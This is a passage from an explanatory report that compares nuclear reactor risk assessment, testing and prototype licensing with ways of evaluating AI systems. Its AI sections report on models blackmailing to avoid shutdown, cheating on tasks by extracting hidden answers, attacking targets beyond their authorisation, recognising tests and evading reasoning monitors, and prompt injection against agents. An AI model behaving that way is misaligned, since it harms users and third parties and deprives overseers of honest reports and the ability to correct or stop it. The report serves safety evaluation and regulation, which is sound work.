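In the example above, the initiating event has a frequency of 0.1 a year on all three paths. Later failures can only make a sequence rarer, so if this figure is right, sorting by it cannot make an accident look rarer than it is. It is also the figure a utility is most likely to have data for.

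The drawback is that the starting frequency does not show which combinations of later failures are dangerous. In a station blackout, for example, a plant loses both its outside power and its backup generators. In another combination, the reactor fails to shut down after an ordinary disturbance. The NRC wrote special rules for both after experience and risk studies showed that the original design basis had not covered them. The proposal would keep those rules, but a new design may have equally dangerous combinations that no rule yet covers.

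The treatment of rare events is a bigger concern. The presidential order behind the proposal directs the NRC to focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". The NRC acknowledges that its new definition could exclude some events that are judged not credible and that no regulation specifically covers. For familiar plants, this could save effort now spent on accidents that decades of data show to be extremely unlikely. For a new design, the frequency of a rare initiating event is often the estimate with the least evidence behind it. An applicant who underestimated that frequency by a factor of 100 could wrongly drop an accident from the list. Beck described a similar difficulty in 1959.

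Applicants would still have to assume a substantial release from the fuel and calculate the resulting dose, crediting only safety-related equipment. Analyzing this bounding accident would catch some of the mistakes. The definitions would apply to applications submitted at least 180 days after a final rule takes effect, and existing applicants and operators could choose to adopt them.

### Risk assessment for AI

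Event trees can be used beyond reactors, and several groups have adapted them to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Artificial Intelligence* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) focuses on finding hazards. Assessors work through a list of the system's aspects, such as its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and what its surroundings allow it to do. They trace possible paths from each aspect to harm in society, and work backwards from harms to possible causes. They then assign each path a likelihood band and a severity band, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

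This comes close to the blank sheet of paper that the reactor committee wanted, since the assessors start from what the system can do rather than from a list of past incidents. The bands also reflect the uncertainty better than exact probabilities would. But where there are no data, the likelihoods still come from the assessors' judgement, and adding up many such judgements can make the total look better founded than the individual judgements are.

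In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the French non-profit SaferAI tried to calculate the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks using nine models, each of which divides an attack into steps. The researchers estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they cause. They asked human experts, and language models acting as experts, what a given score on a hacking benchmark would imply for each quantity. They then ran a simulation that drew values from the resulting ranges many thousands of times to produce a range for the total risk.

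A risk model for AI-assisted crime is structured like a reactor assessment. With invented numbers, suppose 100 criminal groups each make two attempts a year, succeed 5 percent of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If an AI model lets them make three attempts and succeed 8 percent of the time, the expected damage rises to $24 million. Police and insurance records can help with the first estimate. The second depends on how a benchmark score translates into success against real companies, which is mostly a matter of expert opinion. Risk models are still useful for identifying which step matters most, because that result may hold even if the total is wrong by a factor of ten.

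### An event table for an office agent

For example, a company might use an AI agent for software and office work. The agent can read email, edit code and run programs on internal systems, but it needs a person's approval to make payments. A first list of events might look like this.

| Initiating event | Safeguards that must fail | Numbers a developer can estimate | Numbers nobody can yet estimate well |
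|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tries to delete live data by mistake | Block on dangerous commands; backups | All three, from logs, tests and recovery drills | None, while the model and its tasks stay the same |
| Agent writes a security flaw into code | Automated checks; human review | How often reviewers catch flaws planted as a test | How many real flaws everyone misses |
| An email contains hidden instructions to send out customer records | Filter on incoming text; limits on outgoing data | Success of known attacks | Success of attacks not yet invented |
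| Agent fakes a test result to finish a task | Monitor that checks its work; spot checks | How often this happens in trials | Whether it happens as often when the agent thinks nobody is checking |
| Agent deliberately copies secret files and hides the evidence | Access controls; monitor; shutdown by staff | How often the safeguards stop a model told to try | How often the agent would try |

The first row is calculated much like the reactor example. Suppose the agent does 10,000 tasks a year and attempts a wrong deletion in one of every 1,000, or ten a year. If the block fails 1 time in 100 and the backups fail 1 time in 50, the company will permanently lose data 10 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.002 times a year, or once in 500 years. A developer with 1,000 such customers should expect two such losses a year.

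The missing numbers matter more further down the table. The last row has no usable starting frequency, and a clean record would not provide one, because an agent that successfully hid the evidence would also have a clean record.

The bounding approach can help here. AI has no equivalent to a reactor's fixed stock of radioactive material, but the company can limit what the agent can access. An agent without credentials for the customer database cannot easily leak it, whatever its intentions, and the company can work out the worst result of misusing the access the agent does have. This limit is less firm than a physical one because the agent may find a stored password or a flaw in the access controls. The analysis therefore has to include the agent's ability to gain more access.

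### Opponents, copies and a system that resists its safeguards

The probabilities in an event tree describe failures that do not respond to the defences, whereas an attacker looks for the weakest point. Suppose there are three ways into a system, with success rates of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Someone who chose at random would succeed about 3 percent of the time, while someone who had studied the system would succeed 10 percent of the time. If the company closed the easiest way in, the attacker would move to another or invent a fourth. The analyst should therefore use the best attack that a capable team can find within a fixed time, and repeat the exercise as attackers learn. Nuclear security regulators similarly specify the strength and equipment of an attacking force that a plant must resist, without estimating how often one will come.

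Identical copies of an AI agent can also fail together, and the average number of failures doesn't reveal that risk. Suppose 1,000 copies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking data in a year. If they fail independently, the developer should expect about one leak a year, and the chance of ten or more in the same year is about one in ten million. If they instead share a hidden flaw that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of making every copy leak, the expected number of leaks is still one a year. Reactor designers face a milder version of this problem in plants with several reactors. Under NEI 18-04, no risk-significant design-basis event should release material from two or more of them. An AI developer could adopt a similar rule by treating the simultaneous failure of all copies as a separate event, with safeguards that do not depend on the model.

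The hardest case is a system that both starts the accident and works to defeat the safeguards. Suppose a monitor misses 1 percent of an agent's ordinary errors, and a human reviewer misses 10 percent of the errors that get past the monitor. Then one error in 1,000 goes undetected. But an agent trying to avoid detection could wait for a task where both were likely to miss its action, and the chance of both missing it could then be far higher. The earthquake in the reactor example was also a shared cause of failure, but its timing did not depend on when the safeguards were weak. Greater capability can increase both the danger of the action and the chance that it goes undetected, because a model that is better at planning a theft may also be better at deceiving a monitor.

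One answer is to assume that the agent will try to cause harm, rather than estimate how often it would. Reactor designers do the same with a design-basis accident, where they assume that helpful equipment is missing without asking how likely that is. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to an agent working inside an AI company. Testers build models that try to steal data in a replica of the real setting. The developer must then argue that the testers drew out the model's full ability, that the safeguards will work at least as well in real use as in the tests, and that its forecast from the tests is cautious.

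Suppose the testers' model gets past the safeguards in 3 of every 100 attempts, and staff shut it down the first time they catch it. A single agent then has about a 3 percent chance of ever succeeding. If 1,000 copies tried at once, about 30 would succeed before anyone could react. The 3 percent estimate would also be too low if the real agent were better at evasion than the testers' model, which becomes harder to rule out as models surpass their testers. Still, this approach replaces an unanswerable question with one that experiments can at least partly answer.

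### Putting the argument together

An authority needs to know why it should believe the numbers in a risk assessment. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has long required nuclear operators to write safety cases. In *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) made an early argument for using them in AI. They saw a role for them in companies' own decisions and in government regulation, but thought much work remained before safety cases could substantially inform decisions.

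Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) drafted an example template in which a developer argues that a model is not capable enough to create unacceptable cyber risk. The developer lists ways the model could enable an attack, chooses test tasks that represent each of them, and links the results to the main claim. If the model does well on the tasks, the argument fails and the developer needs another kind, such as an argument that the safeguards would hold even if the model tried to cause harm. The difference is similar to that between a reactor too small to cause a large release and one that depends on its cooling systems. A case that depends on safeguards needs more evidence and more continuing supervision.

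The written argument in a safety case makes it easier for a reviewer to find the weakest step, but it also gives the applicant a reason to collect supporting evidence and stop looking for problems. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers, largely because the people preparing it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

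An AI authority could guard against this as Teller's committee did, by having its own experts read the applicant's list of accidents and try to think of a worse one. They would need access to the model and enough time to work with it, since many important failures would be hard to imagine from a written description. If these outsiders found a serious new path to harm within a few weeks, the authority would have good reason to doubt the rest of the list, even if the developer could fix that problem in a day.

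## Evidence from tests before operation

Accident analysis depends on computer models of how heat, fluids and materials behave. A reviewer cannot tell from a calculation alone whether the underlying model is right, and one wrong model can invalidate the analysis of many accidents. Applicants therefore test parts of a new design before the plant runs and compare the measurements with the models' predictions.

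### What the tests have to show

Under section 50.43(e)(1) of the NRC's regulations, an applicant without a prototype plant can use any combination of analysis, tests and experience to show that each safety feature works and that the features work acceptably together. However, it must have data to check its computer models, covering normal operation, disturbances and specified accidents, including the behaviour of a core that has reached equilibrium.

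Tests that represent only a new reactor core can mislead, because long-lived radioactive material builds up before the core reaches equilibrium, and some safety features work better or worse as the fuel ages. A core is at equilibrium when each refuelling leaves about the same mixture of fresh and partly used fuel. Reaching that point takes four or five refuellings in today's water-cooled plants, according to the NRC's *A Regulatory Review Roadmap For Non-Light Water Reactors* (2017).

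The NRC issues the licence only after the applicant has finished all the tests it relies on. The NRC's quality-assurance rules also apply to the test data. A vendor that wants to cite measurements from a research reactor or a plant abroad must show that they meet the same standard as its own data.

### Testing one process or the whole system

A separate-effects test isolates one process, such as the flow of heat from a fuel rod into steam. Engineers use it to check one part of the computer model and to estimate how far off that part could be. An integral-effects test runs many components together, usually in a large rig, to show how they affect one another.

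An applicant normally needs both separate-effects tests and integral tests. Suppose a computer model overestimates by 20 percent both the heat entering a tank and the heat leaving it. The errors cancel, so the model predicts the right temperature in an integral test, but it will predict the wrong temperature in an accident that stops heat from leaving. Separate-effects tests would expose both errors. But a model whose parts are all correct can still miss an interaction, such as steam from one system holding back the water from another.

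In 1991 NRC staff wrote a series of questions for deciding which tests a new design needs, and the 2017 roadmap reprints them with notes. For each safety claim that existing evidence does not support, the applicant works through the questions, starting with the simplest kind of test.

| What is in doubt | Test |
|---|---|
| Whether a component, such as a valve, is reliable enough | Run the component by itself in normal and abnormal conditions |
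| Whether operators can manage the controls | Use a simulator or a mock-up of the control room |
| Whether a system, such as passive cooling, works | Build the system, or a loop without nuclear fuel |
| Whether the chain reaction stays stable | Test fuel and sections of the core in a test reactor |
| Whether systems interfere with one another | Test them together, at reduced scale if that is valid and at full size if not |

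An applicant uses a full-scale prototype only as a last resort. The applicant first considers which tests it can combine, because a combined test costs less and may reveal an interaction that nobody predicted.

Even familiar components may need new tests. Suppose an old plant has two independent valves that each fail 1 time in 100, so both fail together 1 time in 10,000. To be as reliable, a simplified design with a single valve needs one that fails at most 1 time in 10,000. A good record in older plants would not be enough to show this. By the rule of three, the vendor would have to open the valve about 30,000 times without a failure to show it with 95% confidence.

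If the results do not support the claim, the applicant revises either the test or the plant. This choice needs oversight because an applicant could keep adjusting the test until the plant passed. NRC staff can make this harder by reviewing the test plan and observing the tests.

### How a small rig can represent a plant

The American company NuScale designed a small reactor that needs no pumps to circulate its cooling water, because water heated in the core rises, then cools and sinks. NuScale tested the design in a rig at Oregon State University that uses electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel. The rig is about one-third as tall as the reactor, has about 1/255 of its volume, and runs at full pressure and temperature.

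Scaling is the argument that such a rig behaves like the full plant. In a simplified version for this kind of loop, buoyancy drives the water and friction resists it. When the flow is steady, the two balance:

g × β × ΔT × L = K × u²/2

u = √(2 × g × β × ΔT × L/K)

Here u is the speed of the water, g is gravity, L is the height of the loop, ΔT is the temperature difference between its hot and cold sides, β is how much the water expands per degree, and K measures the friction around the loop. Testing at full pressure and temperature keeps β and ΔT the same as in the plant.

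If the designers want each event to take as long in the rig as in the plant, the water should move at a third of the speed, because it has a third of the distance to travel. Reducing L to a third only lowers u to about 58 percent, because of the square root, so the designers must also triple K, for example by putting plates with holes in the water's path. The heating power then has to shrink by the same factor as the volume. Oregon State built the first version of the rig for an earlier 150-megawatt concept, and 1/255 of that is about 0.6 megawatts.

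The rig will not match the plant in every respect. If both were simple cylinders, the rig would have about nine times as much wall per litre of water, so its walls would absorb and lose proportionally more heat. Engineers can calculate this distortion. They give the computer model the rig's actual dimensions, check its predictions against the measurements, and then use the same equations for the plant. The NRC warns that some phenomena can be evaluated only at full scale, so the applicant has to justify the scaling for each claim.

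NuScale also tested individual components and processes separately, including its coiled steam generator tubes in Italy and heat transfer from electrically heated fuel rods in Canada. In the Oregon rig, engineers opened valves and simulated broken pipes, and the water stayed above the heated core. The company's computer model reproduced the pressures and water levels well enough for the NRC to accept the model for this design, with conditions.

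But the rig used electric heaters, which have no chain reaction, so it could not reveal one problem with the design, no matter how long engineers ran it. NuScale's cooling water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons. In some accidents, water boils off and leaves its boron behind, then condenses elsewhere as nearly pure water. If that water flowed back into the core, the chain reaction could restart. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards pressed this concern in 2020, and NuScale changed the design.

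### Cutting the cooling at a real reactor

Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) was a sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho that produced about 62 megawatts of heat. Argonne National Laboratory had run it since the 1960s. On 3 April 1986 its staff disabled the automatic emergency shutdown and switched off the main coolant pumps while the reactor was at full power.

The sodium leaving the core quickly became much hotter. The heat made the core expand, which let more neutrons escape and weakened the chain reaction. Power fell almost to zero within about five minutes, and natural circulation carried away the decay heat. Later that day the staff brought the reactor back to full power and cut off the system that removed heat from the sodium. The reactor shut itself down again, and neither test damaged the fuel.

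The EBR-II tests are unusually good because they used a working reactor with its real fuel, and the team had done milder tests first. They are weaker evidence for a different sodium reactor. Neutrons escape more easily from a small core than from a large one, so thermal expansion may reduce the power less in a large plant. EBR-II also used metal fuel, which conducts heat well, and ceramic fuel responds differently. A vendor whose reactor has a large core or ceramic fuel needs its own analysis, though it can use the EBR-II data to check its computer model.

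Testing a complete nuclear plant is dangerous if the predictions of how it will behave are wrong. In April 1986, operators at Chernobyl ran a test with safety systems disabled, and it destroyed the reactor. The reactor's design allowed its power to rise as its cooling water boiled.

### How developers test AI systems

A capability evaluation measures how well a model performs a set of tasks. One example is OpenAI's Bio-Probe, quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. Because the results were unpublished, the model was unlikely to have learned the answers in training.

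Capability tests can give misleading results when a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. The independent evaluator METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and found that the result depended heavily on how it counted cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same setup.

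In red-teaming, people or automated attackers try to make a system misbehave. One common attack is prompt injection, which hides instructions in an email or web page for an agent to find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79 percent of one set of these attacks, up from 96.23 percent for its predecessor. This is a large improvement, but 0.21 percent still got through. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 attempts.

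Testers can also approximate a separate-effects test by switching off one layer of protection to examine another. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's model with its separate biological filters disabled. An early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. The versions with all safeguards on had refused every request, so testing only the complete system would have missed the weak layer.

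### A trial with 153 novices

A controlled trial measures what people can do with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups: 77 could use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked alone and without supplied protocols on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models ran without their safety filters.

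The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four of those with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of those without it (6.6 percent). Models at the time already beat experts on some biology benchmarks, so a regulator who relied on those benchmarks might have expected a much bigger effect.

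The models may still have made a difference. So few people finished that the 95 percent interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 percent of the internet group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The researchers later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

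Participants often failed to get what they needed from the models, which sometimes gave them wrong DNA sequences. A benchmark of well-formed questions would not reveal these difficulties. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The bigger problem for licensing is that new models can be released faster than a trial can be run and published. The laboratory work ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared the following February. In 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks apart, barely long enough to run the laboratory sessions. The trial is good evidence about the models of mid-2025 but weak evidence about their successors, which may give better answers and require less skill to question.

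### When training fits the test

A developer that finds bad behaviour in a test will try to train it away, and this can ruin the test. Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe attempts to fix this. They generated thousands of similar dilemmas, each offering the model an unethical way to reach its goal, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on answers that rejected the unethical option.

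Training on the first set of answers reduced misbehaviour on the tests from 22 percent to 15 percent. Training on answers that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 percent, and a larger set reduced it to about 1 percent. But this training did not reduce misbehaviour in automated audits that covered other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

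The researchers got better results when they instead trained the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. This produced the same improvement on the original tests with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and it also improved the audit results. A regulator should therefore ask how closely the training resembled the test. A good score is stronger evidence when the test is unlike anything the developer trained on, just as a reactor model is more convincing when it predicts data that nobody used to adjust it.

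### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises or suspects that someone is testing it. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, October 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. According to the summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

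The research group Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. It found written signs that the model was aware of being tested in 41 percent of samples at one reasoning setting and 51 percent at the highest. Because these signs were so common and testing lasted only three days, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

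If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the size of the resulting error depends on which tests it recognises. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 of every 1,000 real opportunities, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a random half of the tests, testers will measure a rate of 1 in 2,000, which is a tolerable error. If it recognises 99 percent, they will measure 1 in 100,000. The error is worst if the model recognises exactly the tests that offer a chance to do serious harm. This is plausible, because such situations are rare in ordinary use and hard to stage convincingly. Testers may also underestimate how often models recognise tests, because they usually count recognition only when the model states it in writing.

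Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra through simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules did not mention the internet, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. The model often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this affected its actions. If the model attacks only targets it correctly believes to be fake, these figures would overstate the danger. But models from other developers have wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before real security incidents.

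### No scaling law for behaviour

The Oregon rig is useful because the same laws of physics govern the rig and the plant. Engineers can use these laws to work out which quantities must match and to estimate the error from those that do not. AI testers have no accepted theory of this kind. They can copy a company's email and software into a simulation, but they do not know which details must match for a model to behave as it would in the real company, or how much a mismatch would change the result.

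Details that look irrelevant can greatly affect test results. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in a test about sabotaging cancer research when the prompt gave it a name other than Claude. Engineers testing physical equipment would not expect its name to affect the results. In the UK institute's test, ruling out internet access more explicitly cut the attacks from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500. That effect makes more sense, but nobody could have calculated its size in advance.

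Two tests of similar behaviour can give very different results. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in 12 percent of the UK institute's runs when the rules left unclear whether this was allowed. The results are compatible because the tests differed, but a regulator who saw only the first would have been too confident that the model would stay within its authorised target.

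Reactor tests miss things too, as the boron problem showed. But the physics of boron and neutrons was already known, so an expert could find the gap by reasoning about what the rig left out. With an AI model, a tester may not know what is missing. Unlike water in a rig, the model may also behave differently because it is being tested.

### Tests built from real use

One answer is to make the test as close as possible to ordinary use. In deployment simulation, the developer takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes the last reply and has the new model write its own. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. After each release, they compared their forecasts of the new model's behavior with what it did.

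The method correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half. OpenAI's older tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, got 7 of 13 right. Most forecasts of the rate were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. Models also showed signs of awareness that they were being tested about as rarely as in real use. These are good results. Checking forecasts after release also gives a regulator a record of how well the test works, which it can rarely get from AI tests.

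Overall, the method was no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one, because many rates hardly changed. Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 put one kind of cheating at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real environments. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering could make the forecasts much more accurate.

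The study also aimed to catch new kinds of misalignment only if they occurred in at least about 3 of every 100,000 replies. At a billion replies a day, that rate would produce about 30,000 cases a day.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because the simulation has to imitate the programs and files they use. OpenAI reran about 54,000 of its own coding tasks in simulation with GPT-6 Astra. When another model was asked to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 43 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected if it could not tell them apart. But GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76 percent in the original traffic, which came from several models. It also received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That gap was about as large when OpenAI excluded runs where either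 model showed awareness, so awareness the models expressed in writing probably does not explain the improvement.

For licensing, the main weakness is that old conversations represent only past uses. They are good evidence about a routine update but much poorer evidence about a model that will run a company's payments for the first time. Outsiders also have trouble checking the results because, as OpenAI acknowledges, developers usually cannot share private conversations with them. Williams and colleagues got weaker but still useful forecasts from a public collection of chats, which an independent tester could use.

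### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity. It could help with evaluation awareness, because researchers might be able to find and suppress the activity linked to recognising a test. Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, and the model then misbehaved more often in some tests. This suggests that awareness had been making some results look better than they should. However, the researchers may have missed some internal signs of awareness, and suppressing the activity may have had other effects on the model.

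Better methods for examining a model's internal activity are becoming more urgent, because written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade a monitor of its reasoning by writing less after learning that the monitor existed. The model could also do much harder tasks without writing out any reasoning. When asked to underperform on purpose, it could evade monitors designed to detect this. As an alternative, OpenAI is investigating monitors that read internal activity. A regulator could already use such methods to look for problems, but finding none is not yet strong evidence of safety.

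### Independent tests, repeated

A regulator can also have several groups write their own tests and run them on each new model. Different testers make different mistakes, and a developer cannot train on a test it has never seen. The UK institute's hacking challenges and SecureBio's discovery of the weak refusals both support this approach. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, reported preliminary findings four days later, and delivered its final report four days before the public release on November 17. OpenAI had time to fix the problem, though probably not to find and fix many more like it.

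Developers currently set most of the terms for outside testing of their models. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, and could not compare the model's written reasoning with that of GPT-5.6 Sol because it had never had access to the older model's reasoning. METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before publishing its summary on GPT-5.6 Sol. A licensing authority could require longer access, protect testers' right to publish, and keep some tests secret until training is over. It would have to keep writing new tests, because a test that developers have seen can end up in the next model's training.

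## Evidence from prototypes and staged release

Tests of components and scaled-down rigs leave some doubt about how a complete system will behave at full size, with real fuel or real users. Someone has to run the complete system to settle that doubt. A regulator can allow this under tight restrictions and loosen them as the results come in. US reactor rules have offered such a route since 1989, and staged release of an AI system works similarly.

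### Running a plant under extra conditions

Under section 50.43(e)(2) of the NRC's regulations, an applicant with a new reactor design can support its safety claims by testing a prototype plant. The tests must cover normal operation, disturbances and specified accidents, including when the core is at equilibrium. The NRC may add requirements on the plant's site, safety features or operation to protect the public and staff during testing.

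Because a prototype is as big as the standard plant, it could cause a full-size accident. It needs a licence of its own, and the NRC must still find it safe enough to run. The extra requirements make up for the missing data. The NRC's 2017 roadmap for reactors not cooled by water gives these examples:

- a remote site
- additional safety systems
- additional emergency preparations
- a start-up in small steps
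- limits on operating values such as power or temperature
- a licence that lasts only a limited time.

The applicant normally chooses the prototype route, but the NRC can require it if a review finds too little data from other tests. The applicant estimates how wrong the safety analysis could be, predicts how much the tests will reduce that error, and proposes conditions that keep the plant safe in the meantime. The NRC expects each condition to address a particular uncertainty.

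For example, suppose a computer model predicts that the worst accident at full power would heat the fuel by 900 degrees from its normal 500, but that rise could be wrong by a third. The fuel could then reach 1,700 degrees, above a limit of 1,600. If the rise is proportional to power, running at 80 percent power keeps the worst case to 500 + 0.8 × 1,200 = 1,460 degrees. If tests then show that the model is wrong by at most a tenth, the worst case at full power is only 1,490 degrees, and the NRC can lift the power limit.

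The NRC can write a condition into the prototype's licence and remove it once the prototype has passed the tests. Later plants of the same design then don't need the condition. The applicant proposes which results would justify lifting each condition, and agreeing on these criteria before testing makes it harder for either side to change the standard after seeing the results.

### Why testing can take years

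An accident during tests in the first weeks would release less caesium-137 and strontium-90, two long-lived radioactive materials, because little of either has built up in a fresh core. Operators can also reduce the decay heat by running the reactor for only a day or so before a test. But new equipment tends to fail more often, and the NRC tells applicants to allow for this.

The NRC sets no standard testing period, but some tests may have to continue until the core reaches equilibrium. The Energy Department proposed at least five years of testing, with annual refuelling, for one planned gas-cooled reactor. A water-cooled plant that refuels every 18 to 24 months would need six to ten years to reach equilibrium.

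Even then, the prototype would not replace all other tests. Engineers need to know how much heat the fuel can survive, and a small test reactor is a safer place to heat it beyond its normal temperature. The NRC expects most applicants to combine data from a prototype with data from other facilities.

### Why developers avoid the route

In 2017 the NRC wrote that the US nuclear industry had considered using prototype plants for many years "but has never done so". This still appears to be true. Developers have built or started several test reactors since then, but under research licences or the Energy Department's own authorisation, neither of which uses the NRC's prototype-plant provision, 50.43(e)(2).

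Until 1970, nearly all of the first US power reactors were legally experiments, with licences meant for facilities that would demonstrate practical value, according to Atomic Insights' *Can prototype nuclear reactors be licensed in the US under current rules?* The American Nuclear Society reports that Fort St. Vrain, a gas-cooled plant in Colorado, had a research and development licence on the understanding that it could be shut down at once if safety problems arose. Coal companies objected that the technology had clearly proved its practical value, since utilities were ordering water-cooled plants by the dozen. The Atomic Energy Commission eventually agreed and dropped that type of licence.

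Cost is now the main objection to prototypes. Testing interrupts electricity sales, and a company that has spent $5 billion to $10 billion on a plant may be unable to wait years for full revenue. A research licence would bring lighter regulation, but a reactor counts as commercial if more than half of its annual cost goes towards producing energy or other things for sale. Atomic Insights still favours prototypes, especially for very small reactors, because running one could resolve questions that otherwise take years of analysis.

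A reader who replied to the article was more worried about the NRC's open-ended power to add requirements. If a developer planned to save money by omitting the containment building, the NRC could require one on the prototype, and the developer might then find it hard to remove from the commercial design. Criteria agreed in advance would reduce this risk only if the developer trusted the NRC to follow them, and no developer has yet tested whether it would.

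### What NRC staff wanted from PRISM and the MHTGR

NRC staff supported prototypes for two Energy Department designs that they reviewed in the 1980s and 1990s. One of them, PRISM, was a sodium-cooled design with up to nine reactor modules, each producing 471 megawatts of heat. The department and General Electric proposed to build one full-size module for safety tests at a government site in Washington State or Idaho.

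The NRC's *Preapplication Safety Evaluation Report for the Power Reactor Innovative Small Module (PRISM)*, published in 1994, describes the plan for testing a reactor module. Engineers would start with ordinary start-up tests, measure how the core responded to heat, and then stage accidents, beginning with the mildest. They would run the most dangerous tests at reduced power or replace them with analysis and laboratory work. Safety tests might take up to half of the module's 60-year life. The owners would eventually add a turbine and sell electricity to recover most of the cost.

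The staff thought the risk of the tests could be acceptable if the plant never depended entirely on untested safety equipment. They were less happy that the prototype lacked the steam generator planned for the real plant and the system for controlling several modules together. The developers had also not shown that one module could represent nine. NRC policy favoured prototypes for such unusual designs but did not require them.

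The staff were stricter with the MHTGR, a helium-cooled reactor. Their initial findings appeared in 1989 in King, Williams and Wilson's *Draft Preapplication Safety Evaluation Report for the Modular High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor*. Passages reproduced in Lyman (2021), *UCS Perspectives on NRC Licensing of Advanced Reactors and Fuels*, show that the staff wanted a prototype at an isolated site to be "mandatory before design certification". They would accept a design without a containment building only after a full-size test had shown that the plant could hold in its radioactive material. The review began in 1986. Ten years later the NRC (1996) issued its final report, still as a draft, and nobody built either prototype.

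### Lyman's case for prototypes first

Edwin Lyman, the Union of Concerned Scientists physicist who opposes looser rules for new reactors, cited these reviews when he addressed the NRC in 2021. The Energy Department was then supporting two demonstration plants, TerraPower's sodium-cooled Natrium and X-energy's gas-cooled Xe-100. Both companies planned to run their first plants commercially. Lyman argued that neither design was mature enough, and that older reactors were too different for experience with them to make up for this.

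His comparison of Natrium with EBR-II, the Idaho reactor that shut itself down safely in the 1986 tests, supports this. Natrium would produce 840 megawatts of heat, more than 13 times as much as EBR-II. Sodium boiling away from the core would weaken the chain reaction in EBR-II but could strengthen it in Natrium. The 1986 tests therefore can't show that Natrium would be safe if its sodium boiled. The Xe-100 would also use up over 17 percent of the material in its fuel, compared with about 13 percent at Fort St. Vrain.

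Lyman also worried that an owner who depends on electricity sales would be reluctant to stop for tests. He wanted the first units to have leak-tight containment buildings, emergency diesel generators built to safety standards, and active emergency cooling. In his 2021 report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, he acknowledged that full-scale demonstrations and extensive safety tests could add "well over a decade" to development. He asked the Energy Department to suspend its programme until the NRC decided whether prototypes were necessary.

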